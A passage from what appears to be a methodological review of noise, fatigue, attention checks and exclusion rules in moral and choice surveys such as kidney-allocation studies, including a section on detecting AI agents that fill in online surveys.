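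While explaining their reasons, four participants changed their minds about whether a feature mattered. One had dismissed weekly work hours as irrelevant, then began to treat them as a sign of a patient's quality of life after the transplant. Others wanted more information about the patients. People who make different assumptions about the missing details on different days could reverse an answer without changing their values.

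### Whether changes last

People who reverse an answer because they have changed their mind for a reason should generally stick to the new one. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong used the third wave of their sacrificial-dilemma study to check this. The odds of reversing between the second and third waves were about five times higher if the participant had already reversed between the first and second, and they concluded that changes did not generally persist.

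The conclusion is stronger than the odds justify. Given average reversal rates of 14% and then 12%, a fivefold difference in odds means that very roughly a third of those who had reversed on a dilemma reversed again, compared with about 9% of everyone else. Most of those who reversed did not return to their original side, though some may have moved to "neither".

If the reversals were pure noise, more answers would have changed back. Suppose a person answers "should" with some fixed probability, and gives one "should" and one "should not" in the first two waves. The two orders are equally likely, so the third answer has a 50% chance of differing from the second, whatever that probability is. If people had changed their minds for good, the figure would be close to zero. A third would fit a mixture in which about two thirds of the reversals were noise and the rest lasted. This is a rough estimate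 from a regression result, and counting the answers directly would be better.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found little sign that reflection caused the changes. Participants' scores on questionnaires about open-minded thinking and enjoyment of thinking, and on a test of the ability to override a tempting wrong answer, barely predicted who would reverse their judgments. About 16% of participants reported changing their mind about a dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it. They accounted for about 19% of the reversals, hardly more than their share. These self-reports are weak evidence, though, since people often don't know why their judgments changed.

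The researchers also considered whether people had become more confident by the second wave. If so, ratings that changed but stayed on the same side should have become more extreme, but only 45% of them did. Passing influences, such as mood or tiredness, remain possible explanations.

### A second look

Nobody in that study asked participants to reconsider. People may need a prompt to do so, because they are poor at spotting their own inconsistencies. *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?* (Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with samples representative of the UK population, in which people noticed inconsistency in other people's judgments more readily than in their own.

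In the largest experiment in *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 participants rated five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale, then rated them all again. In the first round, 62% of the pairs received different ratings. A one-point difference was enough to count, and the two cases in a pair were different stories, so this is not a reversal rate. In the second round, participants reduced 63% of these inconsistencies, including 46% that they removed entirely. They left 30% unchanged and made 7% worse.

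Some of this improvement would have happened by chance. If two ratings differ because one of them was a fluke, a fresh pair of ratings will probably be closer together. But chance would also pull apart some pairs that had matched, so it can't lower the average over all pairs. That average did fall. The total inconsistency score, which could run from 0 to 25, behaved as follows:

| Second round | First-round score | Second-round score |
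|---|---|---|
| Cases shown separately again | 5.11 | 3.68 |
| Paired cases shown together | 5.10 | 2.98 |
| Shown together, after a question about one's own consistency | 5.26 | 2.82 |

People became more consistent even when they saw the cases separately, and the improvement was larger when they saw them side by side. The added question made no statistically clear difference. Seeing two similar cases together may have hinted at what the researchers were looking for. Even so, many people seem to treat an inconsistency as something to fix, which suggests they regard at least one of the conflicting answers as wrong. We can't tell from the experiment whether people would still give the corrected answers a week later.

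### Preferences made on the spot

Calling an answer noisy assumes that the person already had a preference and that the answer departed from it. Some psychologists doubt this because they think people construct preferences while answering. In six experiments with a total of 719 participants, Landy and colleagues compared killing one person directly to save many others with killing one person indirectly to save a few. People judged the direct killing worse when they rated the acts separately, but judged the indirect killing worse when they saw both acts together.

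The type of question also affected answers. In a matching task, the researcher leaves one number blank, such as the number of lives saved, and the participant fills in the value that would make the two options equally good. Participants were more likely to favour the direct killing that saved many people when matching than when choosing between the acts. Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, found the same kind of shift in three studies of cancer programmes that traded survival against suffering. They argue that matching makes people work through the numbers, while choosing and rating draw attention to whatever is vivid or emotional.

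A pairwise survey always asks the same type of question, so these effects don't directly explain why someone reverses an answer to a repeated item. But they make it less plausible that everyone starts with a complete ranking that the survey records. If people form their preferences from whatever they notice first, even the order of the features on the screen could change their answers, and the kidney researchers shuffled that order.

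Constructed preferences can be stable, because someone who builds an answer the same way each time will reach the same answer. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* supports this possibility. Participants judged how many civilians should be sacrificed in 21 wartime scenarios, and the researchers tested whether the judgments obeyed the axioms of rational choice and changed sensibly depending on whether the people at risk had consented.

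### Which reversals are noise

The case for treating changed answers on close calls as noise is that they scatter around a leaning, which repeating the question would reveal. A person who picks the slightly lower-scoring patient also gives up little by their own standards.

But an indifferent person makes no mistake by choosing A one day and B the next. Boerstler and colleagues point out that "either will do" can be a stable strategy, although the patients care which of them is chosen. Many of those who chose the coin may have held the considered view that neither patient had the better claim, and a forced choice gave them no way to express it. A researcher who discards answers near the boundary between choosing A and choosing B as unreliable also loses the best evidence of how a person weighs the features.

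Indifference can produce an accidental cycle just as a slip can, so researchers counting cycles should include close calls in the noise estimate, whether or not anyone made a mistake. They have to estimate noise separately for each item, because people depart from their usual answer far more often on hard items than on easy ones.

A lasting change of rule or opinion is different from random error, but it can also produce a cycle. For example, someone might rank patients by waiting time in the first half of a survey and by years of life in the second. Each ranking is transitive, but the combined answers may not be, and averaging them would describe neither ranking. Reversals caused by a passing mood or momentary emphasis are harder to classify, because they count as errors only if the person has a fixed underlying preference.

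## Whether answers become less reliable as a survey goes on

In choice surveys of 8 to 16 questions, people's answers mostly stay as reliable as at the start or become slightly more so. Some longer surveys show signs of fatigue, usually small. Moral surveys can be longer still, with 60 questions in one session on kidney allocation and 126 in Wasson and colleagues' set of vignette pairs. There is less evidence about surveys of that length, and it is less direct.

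### What counts as fatigue

Fatigue here means a fall in reliability that comes from an item's later position in the survey, whether or not the respondent feels tired. For example, a respondent shows fatigue if, when asked again, they would reverse 20% of their answers to items placed at the start but 30% if the same items came at the end. The cause may be boredom as much as tiredness, and Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012) point out in *Not bored yet* that researchers can't tell the two apart in practice.

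Unlike fatigue, learning makes answers more reliable, as people get used to the format or work out what they think. *How Much Credence Does It Take?* (Lagerkvist, Hess and Johansson, 2017) cites evidence that shoppers rely heavily on brand or country of origin in their first choice and draw finer distinctions later. If people both learn and tire during a survey, their reliability may rise and then fall, or stay flat because the two effects cancel out.

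Simplification means basing answers on fewer features, as in the drift between kidney sessions described in the previous section. A respondent who stops weighing eight features and considers only years of life gained may answer more consistently than before, but with less thought.

If careless respondents drop out halfway, the remaining answers will look more reliable even though nobody is answering more carefully. Longer surveys don't always lose more respondents, though. *Seasonality Effects on Consumers Preferences Over Quality Attributes of Different Beef Products* (2019) describes an experiment by Bech and colleagues in which response rates were the same whether people faced 5, 9 or 17 choices.

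People's preferences can also change during a survey without becoming less reliable. In *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'* (2025), participants chose which of two equally large groups of hostages to save. Some received feedback that marked a choice "correct" if it followed an arbitrary rule about how the people were arranged in the picture. They kept following the rule in 20 more choices without feedback. A researcher comparing their first and last choices could mistake this change for fatigue.

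### The scale parameter

Most researchers who study fatigue don't repeat questions. They infer reliability from a choice model like the Bradley-Terry model in the previous section, with one more number, the scale s, which multiplies the gap between the two options' scores:

P(choose the higher-scoring option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × gap))

People nearly always choose the higher-scoring option when s is large, and they choose at random when s is zero. Fatigue lowers s and learning raises it.

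Suppose a respondent chooses the higher-scoring patient 86% of the time, the rate at which people gave their usual answer on the hard kidney items in Study Two. With s at 1, the gap must be about 1.82. If s then falls by 20%, s × gap falls to 1.45 and the probability to 81%. The error rate rises from 14% to 19%, and the reversal rate from 24% to about 31%.

The same fall in s affects other items differently:

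| Gap between the scores | Reversal rate with s = 1 | Reversal rate with s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 39% | 43% |
| 2 | 21% | 28% |
| 3 | 9% | 15% |
| 4 | 4% | 8% |

Fatigue barely affects how consistently people answer the closest comparisons, because their answers to those are already almost random. It increases inconsistency most on moderately difficult comparisons, so a researcher who repeated only the closest ones could miss the effect.

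Many papers report error variance instead of scale. The variance is proportional to 1/s², so the same 20% fall in s raises it by 56%, even though the fall affects only about one answer in twenty.

To look for fatigue, researchers let s vary with a question's position in the survey and compare later choices with the first. They need to randomise the question order, or harder questions near the end would look like fatigue. Hess and colleagues doubt that most earlier studies randomised it.

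Even with a random order, the scale s is an indirect measure of reliability. Researchers usually estimate it from a whole sample, so it reflects how well one set of weights predicts everybody's choices. If people's weights diverged during the survey, s could fall even if each person was perfectly consistent. Mixed logit models, which let the weights vary between people, reduce this problem. A fall in s also looks exactly like every feature mattering less, as Campbell, Boeri and colleagues (2015) acknowledge in *Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments*.

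*Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) offers a more flexible test of whether any feature's influence on choices depends on the question's position in the survey. But learning or simplification could produce a positive result as easily as fatigue could.

### Surveys with 8 to 16 choices

Much of the worry about fatigue goes back to Bradley and Daly (1994), in *Use of the logit scaling approach to test for rank-order and fatigue*. Their respondents made up to 16 choices between two options, 13 on average, and the scale fell significantly along the way. Hess and colleagues thought that researchers were giving too much weight to a single dataset, and tested five transport surveys that had all randomised the order of the choices. These are the results from their simpler models, which assume the same weights for everyone:

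| Survey | People | Choices per person | Scale on the last choice (first choice = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta toll road, first sample | 1,563 | 8 | 1.00 |
| Atlanta toll road, second sample | 1,146 | 8 | 1.17 |
| Atlanta toll road, third sample | 1,110 | 8 | 1.23 |
| Rail time, cost and safety | 397 | 15 | 1.61 |
| Danish commuters | 472 | Up to 8 | 1.21 |
| Danish non-commuters | 1,725 | Up to 8 | 0.61 |
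| Sydney commuters | 237 | 16 | 1.34 |
| Sydney non-commuters | 205 | 16 | 1.09 |

A second Australian survey, with 304 commuters and 16 choices each, also showed no fatigue and possibly some learning. Many of the increases in the table could be due to chance. Only the second and third Atlanta samples and the Danish non-commuters ended at a scale that differed significantly from 1.

The Danish non-commuters' scale dropped to 0.35 on the second choice, then partly recovered and stayed between 0.55 and 0.84. The drop came too early to look like fatigue. On the first choice, so many of them picked the option on the left that travel time had no detectable effect. This made their answers easy to predict, so the model assigned a high scale to the choices they had probably thought about least. Several other researchers have found that the first choice in a survey is unusual, which makes it a poor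 baseline for judging the rest.

Hess and colleagues suggest that Bradley and Daly's result differed because of their survey's design. Each respondent had nine alternatives, which reappeared in new pairs until the researchers could infer a full ranking, and this repetition may have bored people. If boredom explains the result, moral surveys that look for preference cycles may have the same problem, because they have to compare every pair on a fixed list. With seven vignettes, a respondent sees each one six times. A kidney survey of the same length, with new patients in most questions, might be less tiring.

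Another possible explanation is that the people who answered the last questions were less consistent from the start. Bradley and Daly's respondents stopped once their ranking was clear, so only people whose ranking took longest to establish reached those questions.

Changes in answers over the course of a survey can be hard to interpret. In *Balancing the rota*, Dall'Ora, Barker and colleagues (2026) had 1,449 UK nurses make 12 forced choices between two shift patterns. Adding each choice's position to the model improved its fit by a small but statistically clear amount. The nurses' dislike of losing whole weekends grew as they went on, while their views on night work and pay stayed about the same. Fatigue in the strict sense would have weakened the influence of all the features together. Dall'Ora and colleagues say they can't separate fatigue from preferences becoming clearer or strategic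 answers. Their article also doesn't mention randomising the order of the choices, so the content of the later ones may have contributed.

### Longer surveys

The case for fatigue is stronger in longer surveys, though many of the results are mixed. Hess and colleagues' review includes these:

- Caussade and colleagues (2005) found learning over the first nine choices and fatigue afterwards. Hu (2006) found the same pattern, with the turn after six.
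- Bech and colleagues (2010) gave different people different numbers of choices. Error variance was slightly higher with 17 choices than with 5, but lower with 9 than with 5.
- Brazell and Louviere (1996) used 96 choices, and the scale rose up to a point before falling.
- Bateman and colleagues (2008) found that the last of 16 choices was the most reliable.

Savage and Waldman (2008), also in the review, compared people who answered by mail with people who answered online. Only the online group's answers got worse as the survey went on. Participants in the kidney surveys also answered online, so their answers may have got worse too.

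Sawtooth Software's *Respondent Fatigue in Choice-Based Conjoint* (2024), a presentation at a survey-software company's conference, covers three studies with 32 choices each. The researchers asked people how tired they were, planted trap questions and tracked how well a model fitted the answers. They concluded that fatigue exists but has limited implications for practitioners.

That conclusion doesn't carry over directly to moral surveys. Choice surveys for companies or transport planners mostly aim to measure how much one feature is worth relative to another, such as an hour's travel in money. A lower scale shrinks all the weights by the same proportion, so it doesn't change these ratios. Hess and colleagues confirmed that letting the scale vary by position hardly changed the ratios in their data. But the scale itself matters to researchers who count reversals or preference cycles, because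 it determines how many of them noise will produce.

### Averages and individuals

The average may stay flat even when individuals are changing in different directions. Campbell and colleagues asked 624 people in the Republic of Ireland and Northern Ireland to make 16 choices about protecting rare fish. When they assumed one pattern for everybody, the scale was about 12% lower in the last four choices than in the previous four. That would raise a 24% reversal rate to about 28%. Even this small drop may be overstated, because they divided the survey into phases partly according to which division best fitted the data, which tends to exaggerate the differences between phases.

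Campbell and colleagues then let the pattern vary between people. About two thirds of respondents kept the same preferences and the same level of noise throughout. They describe nearly all the others as showing both learning and fatigue, but count any difference between the late choices and the middle ones as fatigue, whatever its direction.

The estimates for the unstable minority fit people falling back on a simple rule, such as choosing the cheapest option, better than they fit people answering more erratically. In the model that let both preferences and noise change, people whose preferences shifted put dozens of times as much weight on cost at the beginning and end as in the middle. In a model that let only the noise change, the unstable group's late choices had a much higher scale than their middle ones, which means the late choices were easier to predict.

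Laboratory experiments can produce larger declines. *Time-Evolving Psychological Processes Over Repeated Decisions* (2019) reanalyses three highly cited experiments in which people made a simple decision repeatedly. In one of them, average accuracy fell from about 90% to just above 80%. If all the decisions had been equally hard, the scale would have fallen by roughly a third. Again, some people became less accurate and others improved. These tasks had correct answers, so researchers could count errors without repeating any decisions.

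### Repeated moral questions

In *Temporal variability in moral value judgement*, Surdina and Sanborn (2017) gave psychology students the Moral Foundations Questionnaire six times in one sitting. The questionnaire had 36 items, including a few added questions, so each student made 216 judgments. The session took 20–25 minutes, including a six-minute word puzzle before the last two rounds. Students answered by moving a slider, which made it hard to remember and repeat an earlier answer exactly. The researchers excluded 14 students who failed check questions and analysed the answers of the remaining 66.

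Average answers changed after the first round, when the questions were new, but did not change significantly after that. The variance fell slightly after the first round and then stayed roughly level.

This looks like brief learning followed by stability. But Surdina and Sanborn's variance measures how widely a student's answers to different questions about the same area of morality, such as loyalty, were spread within a round. That isn't reliability in the sense used here. More random answers would probably increase the variance, but a bored student who left the slider in roughly the same place every time would reduce it, and the two effects could offset each other. The puzzle may also have refreshed students who were beginning to tire.

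*Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (Witzig, 2024) comes closer to a direct test. In a laboratory, 300 people each made 240 choices between taking a sum of money for themselves and giving another sum to someone else. These were 48 different choices, each shown five times in random order. Witzig measured how much a person's five answers to each choice varied, and checked whether they varied more when the fifth showing came later. Witzig found no such increase, as the estimated trend was slightly downward and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

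Inconsistency didn't visibly grow over 240 choices, which is encouraging, but the test was not very sensitive. When five showings fall at random among 240 positions, about 87% of sets include an answer from the final third, and most also include early answers. Comparing pairs of early answers with pairs of late answers would be a stronger test, and Witzig's experiment produced the data for it. The choices were also simpler than kidney items, with two amounts of money to compare instead of eight features for each patient.

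### People who are already tired

Enough tiredness can make choices less repeatable. In *Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies* (Mullette-Gillman, Leong and Kurnianingsih, 2015), one group of students spent 60–90 minutes on a demanding memory task, judging up to 2,100 times whether a letter on a screen matched the one two places earlier. A control group watched nature films and cartoons. Both groups chose between guaranteed amounts of money and gambles before and after these activities.

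The researchers calculated a premium for each person. For gains, this is how much a gamble's average payoff had to exceed a guaranteed amount before the person would choose the gamble, so a premium of 0.2 means 20% more. The tired group's average premiums did not change significantly more than the control group's, but the changes varied much more from person to person. For gambles with known odds of winning money, the changes had a standard deviation of 0.72 in the tired group and 0.21 in the control group.

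| Type of gamble | Spread of changes, control group | Spread of changes, tired group |
|---|---|---|
| Gains, known odds | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Gains, unknown odds | 0.74 | 1.28 |
| Losses, known odds | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Losses, unknown odds | 0.30 | 0.55 |

Average preferences can hold steady while individuals become less consistent. For example, a moral survey might find the same 60–40 split on an item whether respondents saw it early or late, even if people were reversing their own answers more often by the end.

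The first row of the table covers only 14 people in the control group and 30 in the tired group, because the researchers couldn't calculate a premium for everyone. They also recruited 32 of the tired participants in a second round that had no new control group, so assignment to the groups wasn't fully random. And the increase didn't appear in the measures of which information people relied on, such as the chance of winning, where the changes were spread about equally widely in both groups.

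The experiment's memory task was also much longer and more taxing than a 22-minute kidney session, lasting an hour or more. The results are therefore better evidence about people who start a survey after a hard day's work than about how the survey itself affects people.

### A direct test

Neither kidney paper reports whether people reversed themselves more often late in a session. Surdina and Sanborn used sliders instead of forced choices, and Witzig's participants divided money. So none of these studies shows how often people reverse their choices at different points in a long, forced-choice moral survey.

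A simple experiment could measure the effect of fatigue. In a survey with 126 pairs, for example, researchers could choose 12 to repeat. Each participant would see six of them twice within the first 40 questions and the other six twice within the last 40, with about the same number of questions between showings. Researchers would randomly choose which six each participant saw early, so that the early and late pairs were equally hard on average. If fatigue made answers less reliable, participants would reverse their answers more often on the late pairs.

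Both showings of an item need to fall in the same part of the survey. If one came early and the other late, researchers couldn't tell whether someone who reversed their answer had grown careless or changed their mind.

A few steps would make the test more sensitive. Practice questions would keep the unusual first choices out of the comparison. The repeated items should be moderately difficult, because a lower scale has the largest effect on those items. Researchers should compare early and late answers only among people who finished, so that dropout can't make the late answers look better.

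The sample could be fairly small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the reversal rate from 24% to 31%, researchers would need about 700 early pairs of answers and 700 late ones. If each person gave six of each, and the pairs are treated as independent, that would take around 120 people. Campbell and colleagues' 12% fall in scale implies a rise to only 28%, which would take a little over 300 people to detect.

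Keswani and colleagues may already have enough data for a version of this test. Six items appeared twice in every session, giving more than 7,000 pairs of answers from the same sitting. If the items came in random order and the published data record that order, about a quarter of these pairs would fall entirely in the first half of a session and another quarter entirely in the second half. Comparing these two groups could show whether people tire over 60 kidney questions, though not whether they tire over 126.

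Researchers who use repeated items to estimate noise should spread them over the whole survey. An error rate from the first 20 questions could be too low for the last 20 if people tire, or too high if they improve with practice.

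## What attention checks and response times can and cannot detect

Attention checks catch most people who click at random throughout a survey, but they miss most of those who only occasionally stop reading. Response times are a poor substitute, because careful people answer easy questions quickly and hard ones slowly. Using either tool to decide whose answers count can also make people look more consistent than they are.

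### Checks with an obvious answer

The usual check in a kidney survey is a pair of patients, one of whom no attentive person would choose. Boerstler and colleagues put two such pairs in every session of 60. In each, one patient would lose years of life by having the transplant. Keswani and colleagues also used two per session, including this one:

| Feature | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
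| Child dependents | 1 | 1 |
| Years of life gained from the transplant | 15 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly work hours after the transplant | 40 | 0 |
| Alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis | 0 | 0 |
| Past serious crimes | 0 | 1 |
| Weight | Normal | Normal |
| Chance of rejecting the kidney | 0% | 100% |

In one check, every feature that differs favours patient A. In the other, every differing feature also favours one patient, and in both checks that patient has waited longer. A respondent who reads only the waiting-list line will therefore pass, so these checks can't detect people who simplify the task by looking at a single feature. In the checks with negative life-years, someone who sincerely goes by waiting time alone could fail if the patient who would lose years of life had waited longer.

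The Moral Foundations Questionnaire includes two catch questions. One asks how relevant it is to right and wrong "whether or not someone was good at math", and the other asks whether the respondent agrees that it is better to do good than to do bad. The sensible answers lie at opposite ends of the scale, so a respondent who gives the same answer to everything will get at least one wrong. Surdina and Sanborn used these questions to exclude 14 students. Each student answered both questions six times, so if one wrong answer was enough for exclusion, even an attentive student had 12 chances to slip.

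Researchers can also tailor a check to the respondent. Amster, Akirav and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?*, asked members of an Israeli internet panel how they would ideally divide a public budget, then had them choose between budgets in pairs. Two pairs included the respondent's own ideal, and the study excluded anyone who turned it down. The abstract reports that 1,778 of 3,408 sets of answers passed (52%), while the main text reports 3,239 of 5,162 (63%).

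Carelessness may not explain all of these failures. The most common ideal for a three-way budget was 40, 30 and 30, which suggests that some people typed the first tidy split that came to mind. They could later have sincerely preferred a different budget.

### How much two checks can catch

Suppose someone clicks at random on a share r of the items and answers the rest carefully. Random clicking gives the right answer to a two-option check half the time, so this person passes a check with probability 1 − r/2. For k checks, the chance of passing them all is:

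P(pass all) = (1 − r/2)^k

A kidney session has two checks, three sessions have six, and five sessions have ten.

| Items clicked at random | Passes 2 checks | Passes 6 checks | Passes 10 checks | Error added, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 74% | 60% | 5 points |
| 20% | 81% | 53% | 35% | 10 points |
| 50% | 56% | 18% | 6% | 25 points |
| 100% | 25% | 2% | 0.1% | 50 points |

One in four people who answer every question at random will pass the attention checks in a single session. Hardly any will pass them in all three sessions, so the main results of the larger kidney study should include very few such people.

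The checks are much less likely to catch partial inattention. Someone who clicks at random on a fifth of the items passes two checks 81% of the time and all six more than half the time. Half of the random clicks will go against the person's preference, so someone who otherwise makes no errors would have an error rate of 10%. On a hard item with an error rate of 14%, the random clicks would raise that rate to 21% (0.8 × 14%, plus 10%) and the reversal rate from 24% to 33%.

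Boerstler and colleagues discarded any session in which a participant failed an attention check, but kept that person's other sessions. Under this rule, someone who clicks at random on a fifth of the items would lose about one session in five. The remaining sessions would be nearly as noisy as the discarded ones.

The table assumes that attention comes and goes at random, but some people may instead read the first 48 items and click through the last 12. They will pass both checks if both come early. Survey designers who worry about fatigue should therefore put at least one check near the end. They should also put the right answer on the left in one check and on the right in the other, because someone who always picks the left-hand patient will then fail one of them. Amster and colleagues removed anyone who chose the same side throughout.

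A high failure rate suggests that some of the people who passed may also have been inattentive. Suppose that all 1,923 failures in Amster and colleagues' main text came from people who clicked at random. Such people would pass both checks 25% of the time, so another 641 would have passed by luck, making up about a fifth of the 3,239 sets of answers kept. The share would be lower if some of the failures were mistakes by attentive people.

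### Measuring inattention instead of screening for it

Two attention checks only show whether each person passed or failed, but easy items repeated many times can show how often people's attention lapses. On the easy items in Boerstler and colleagues' Study Two, people departed from their usual answer at most 1.0% of the time. If a lapse produces a random click, half of all lapses will match the usual answer by chance, so people clicked at random on at most about 2% of these items.

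The same calculation is less reassuring for the larger kidney study. People departed from their usual answer at least 6% of the time on every item, which would mean they clicked randomly on up to 12% of items. That estimate is probably too high, because some departures may have been deliberate choices.

Amster and colleagues found still more apparent lapses among people who had passed their checks. In one poll, each pair contained a randomly generated budget and the same budget moved part of the way towards the respondent's ideal. The 84 respondents should nearly always have preferred the closer budget, but they chose it only 88% of the time. If all the other answers came from random clicking, they clicked at random on about 24% of pairs. Someone who clicks at random that often still has a 77% chance of passing two checks.

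Amster and colleagues also tested whether these errors happened mainly when the two budgets were similar. Forty people always chose the closer budget. Allowing one wrong answer in ten on any pair added 23 people to this group, but allowing wrong answers only on the most similar pairs added just 10. People did worse when the two budgets were nearly identical, choosing the closer one 77% of the time, but they didn't steadily improve as the difference grew. The researchers concluded that most of the errors were not due to the budgets being similar. Hard kidney items look different, since people who almost never make mistakes on easy items still reverse their choices on hard ones.

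### Who is left after exclusion

Dropout removed far more people from the larger kidney study than the attention checks did.

| Keswani and colleagues' participants | People | Share of those who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Took part | 1,410 | 100% |
| Passed the attention checks | 1,227 | 87% |
| Valid answers in at least three sessions | 404 | 29% |
| Valid answers in at least four sessions | 318 | 23% |
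| Valid answers in all five sessions | 132 | 9% |

The checks removed 183 people, and another 823 did not give valid answers in three sessions. In the smaller studies, only 17 of the 30 recruits in Study One and 29 of the 82 in Study Two answered all 600 questions.

Nobody knows whether the people who left gave noisier answers than those who stayed. In the larger study, researchers could find out by comparing how often the 823 and the 404 reversed their answers within the first session.

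### Excluding people for inconsistency

Some researchers use a repeated item as an attention check. For example, *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents* (Kumar, Tele and colleagues, 2023) added one repeated question to ten choices between treatment plans to test whether respondents chose consistently.

A repeated item with two options is a weak attention check, because someone who clicks at random will match their earlier answer half the time. It also flags careful people when the choice is close. Suppose 5 of 100 respondents click at random, and the other 95 find the repeated item difficult and reverse their answer 20% of the time. Excluding everyone who reverses would remove two or three of the random clickers and 19 of the careful people. With an easy item that careful people reverse 2% of the time, the same rule would remove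 as many random clickers but only about two careful people.

The Defining Issues Test, a long-established measure of moral judgment, excludes people for inconsistency on a larger scale. It presents dilemmas, such as whether a father should steal food for his starving family, and follows each with 12 considerations. People rate the importance of every consideration and then rank the top four. Ranking one consideration first but rating another as more important is a contradiction, and the test's designers treat too many contradictions as a sign of random answers. They also exclude people who leave out too many answers, give nearly all the considerations the same rating, or favour planted statements that sound lofty but mean nothing.

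Deciding how many contradictions are too many takes judgment, because serious respondents also change their minds as they work through the list. In *DIT2*, Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) revised the cutoffs by trial and error. They made fake answer sheets, some from a table of random numbers and others by filling in the bubbles in the shape of a Christmas tree, and looked for cutoffs that would catch every fake without weakening the test's results.

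Of 200 people, the old checks excluded 46 (23%) and the new ones excluded 8 (4%). Among ninth graders, who were about 15 years old, the old checks excluded 58% and the new ones 11%. Most of the ninth graders the old checks excluded had presumably answered in good faith, though not very consistently.

Scores on the revised test, which had looser checks, correlated more strongly with education (0.69) than scores on the original did (0.62). Rest and colleagues suggest that the old checks had weakened the correlation by removing so many of the youngest people, who had the lowest scores. They also changed the scoring method, so the checks probably account for only part of the difference.

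Exclusions like these are tolerable when researchers want to know how moral judgment relates to education. They are fatal when the question is how consistent people are, because the answer then depends on the cutoff. Suppose everyone in a survey is equally noisy and has a 24% chance of reversing on each of six repeated items. By luck alone, some people will reverse several times and others never:

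| Reversals on six items | Share of people |
|---|---|
| 0 | 19% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 or more | 44% |

If researchers exclude everyone with two or more reversals, the reversal rate among the rest is 11%. The same people would still reverse 24% of the time on six new items, because the cutoff lowers the measured rate without making anyone more reliable.

Screening for preference cycles would create the same problem. If a researcher removes people for choosing in circles and then reports how rarely people do so, the exclusions guarantee a low rate. Comparing a language model with this screened group would be biased against the model, because its worst runs are still included.

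Researchers who want to screen for consistency can use some repeated items to decide whom to exclude and others to measure the reversal rate. If they used the same items for both, keeping people who were consistent by luck would make the rate look too low. Even with separate items, the remaining sample would be steadier than the public if some people really are noisier than others, so researchers should report the rate with and without the exclusions. Checks with an obvious answer are safer, because careful people rarely fail them even if they often change their minds about hard cases.

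### Answers written by AI

Attention checks were meant to catch careless people. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that language models can reliably follow complicated instructions, so checks that depend on careful reading don't stop them. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that completes surveys by itself. Across 6,000 trials, it passed 99.8% of the data-quality checks, including logic puzzles and questions designed to expose machines.

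More recently, researchers have tried to measure how many respondents use AI agents. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Five tests caught many agents while almost never flagging a person, and none of the five was an ordinary attention check. The best one looked for text that was typed too fast, too evenly or with too few keystrokes. Others used hidden instructions that only a machine would read.

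In an audit of seven survey platforms, 6% of respondents on Prolific, 20% on Qualtrics and 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk failed at least one of the five tests, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some of those who failed may have looked up or pasted in answers. Boerstler and colleagues recruited through Prolific and Keswani and colleagues through Qualtrics, but both studies came out before the audit, so its rates don't apply to them directly.

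Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found a similar contrast in the summer of 2025. They looked for signs, such as pasted text, that people had used AI to answer open-ended questions. Fewer than 10% of respondents on Prolific showed such signs, but more than 80% did on Mechanical Turk. All of them had approval ratings above 98%, so a high rating is little protection. These estimates are rough, because people also paste text for other reasons. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. That figure is better read as an upper limit on the share who used AI.

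Experts disagree about how serious the problem is. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and others overstate it and treat different risks as one, although one of these critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Litman, who found that many apparent bots were people abroad with little English who filled in surveys for money. An attention check has a fair chance of catching those people, since someone who can't read the question has to guess.

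Zhang and colleagues' results partly support both sides. Their tests caught every agent whose designer didn't know which tests to expect, except some that had a person's help. One designer who knew the tests in advance built an agent that the tests never caught, but it cost $6.23 to complete each survey, which paid $1.

AI-assisted responses are hard to detect in pairwise moral surveys because respondents click instead of typing. There is no typing or pasting to record, and no text to check for machine writing. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) also found that programs for recognising machine-written text are unreliable against an agent that plays a consistent character. Researchers could add an open-ended question, such as asking people to explain one of their choices, and record how they type the answer. Hidden instructions to pick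 a particular option would also work in a forced-choice format.

AI-generated answers can change the results of a moral survey. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Those who failed the detection tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 among those who passed. On Mechanical Turk, removing the suspected AI answers lowered the average from 2.33 to 1.22, which was no longer clearly different from the in-person group's average.

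An AI agent that takes the survey could raise or lower measured consistency, depending on how it answers. If it always gave the same answer to a repeated item, it would lower the reversal rate, and excluding inconsistent people would increase its share of the sample. Anyone who then used the survey as a human standard for language models would partly be comparing them with answers from a language model.

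### Fast and slow answers

A very fast answer suggests that the person didn't read the question. If haste caused many of the reversals in the kidney studies, discarding fast answers should have made people look more stable. Boerstler and colleagues tried three cutoffs on the repeated items:

| Answers kept | Stability, Study One | Stability, Study Two |
|---|---|---|
| All | 96.1% | 93.1% |
| 3 seconds or longer | 95.9% | 93.0% |
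| 6 seconds or longer | 97.8% | 92.8% |
| 9 seconds or longer | 97.6% | 92.1% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but the comparison pools easy and hard items. In Study Two, people averaged 7.5 to 7.8 seconds on the easy items and 8.8 to 9.8 on the hard ones. Dropping fast answers therefore leaves a larger share of hard items, which could hide a small gain in stability.

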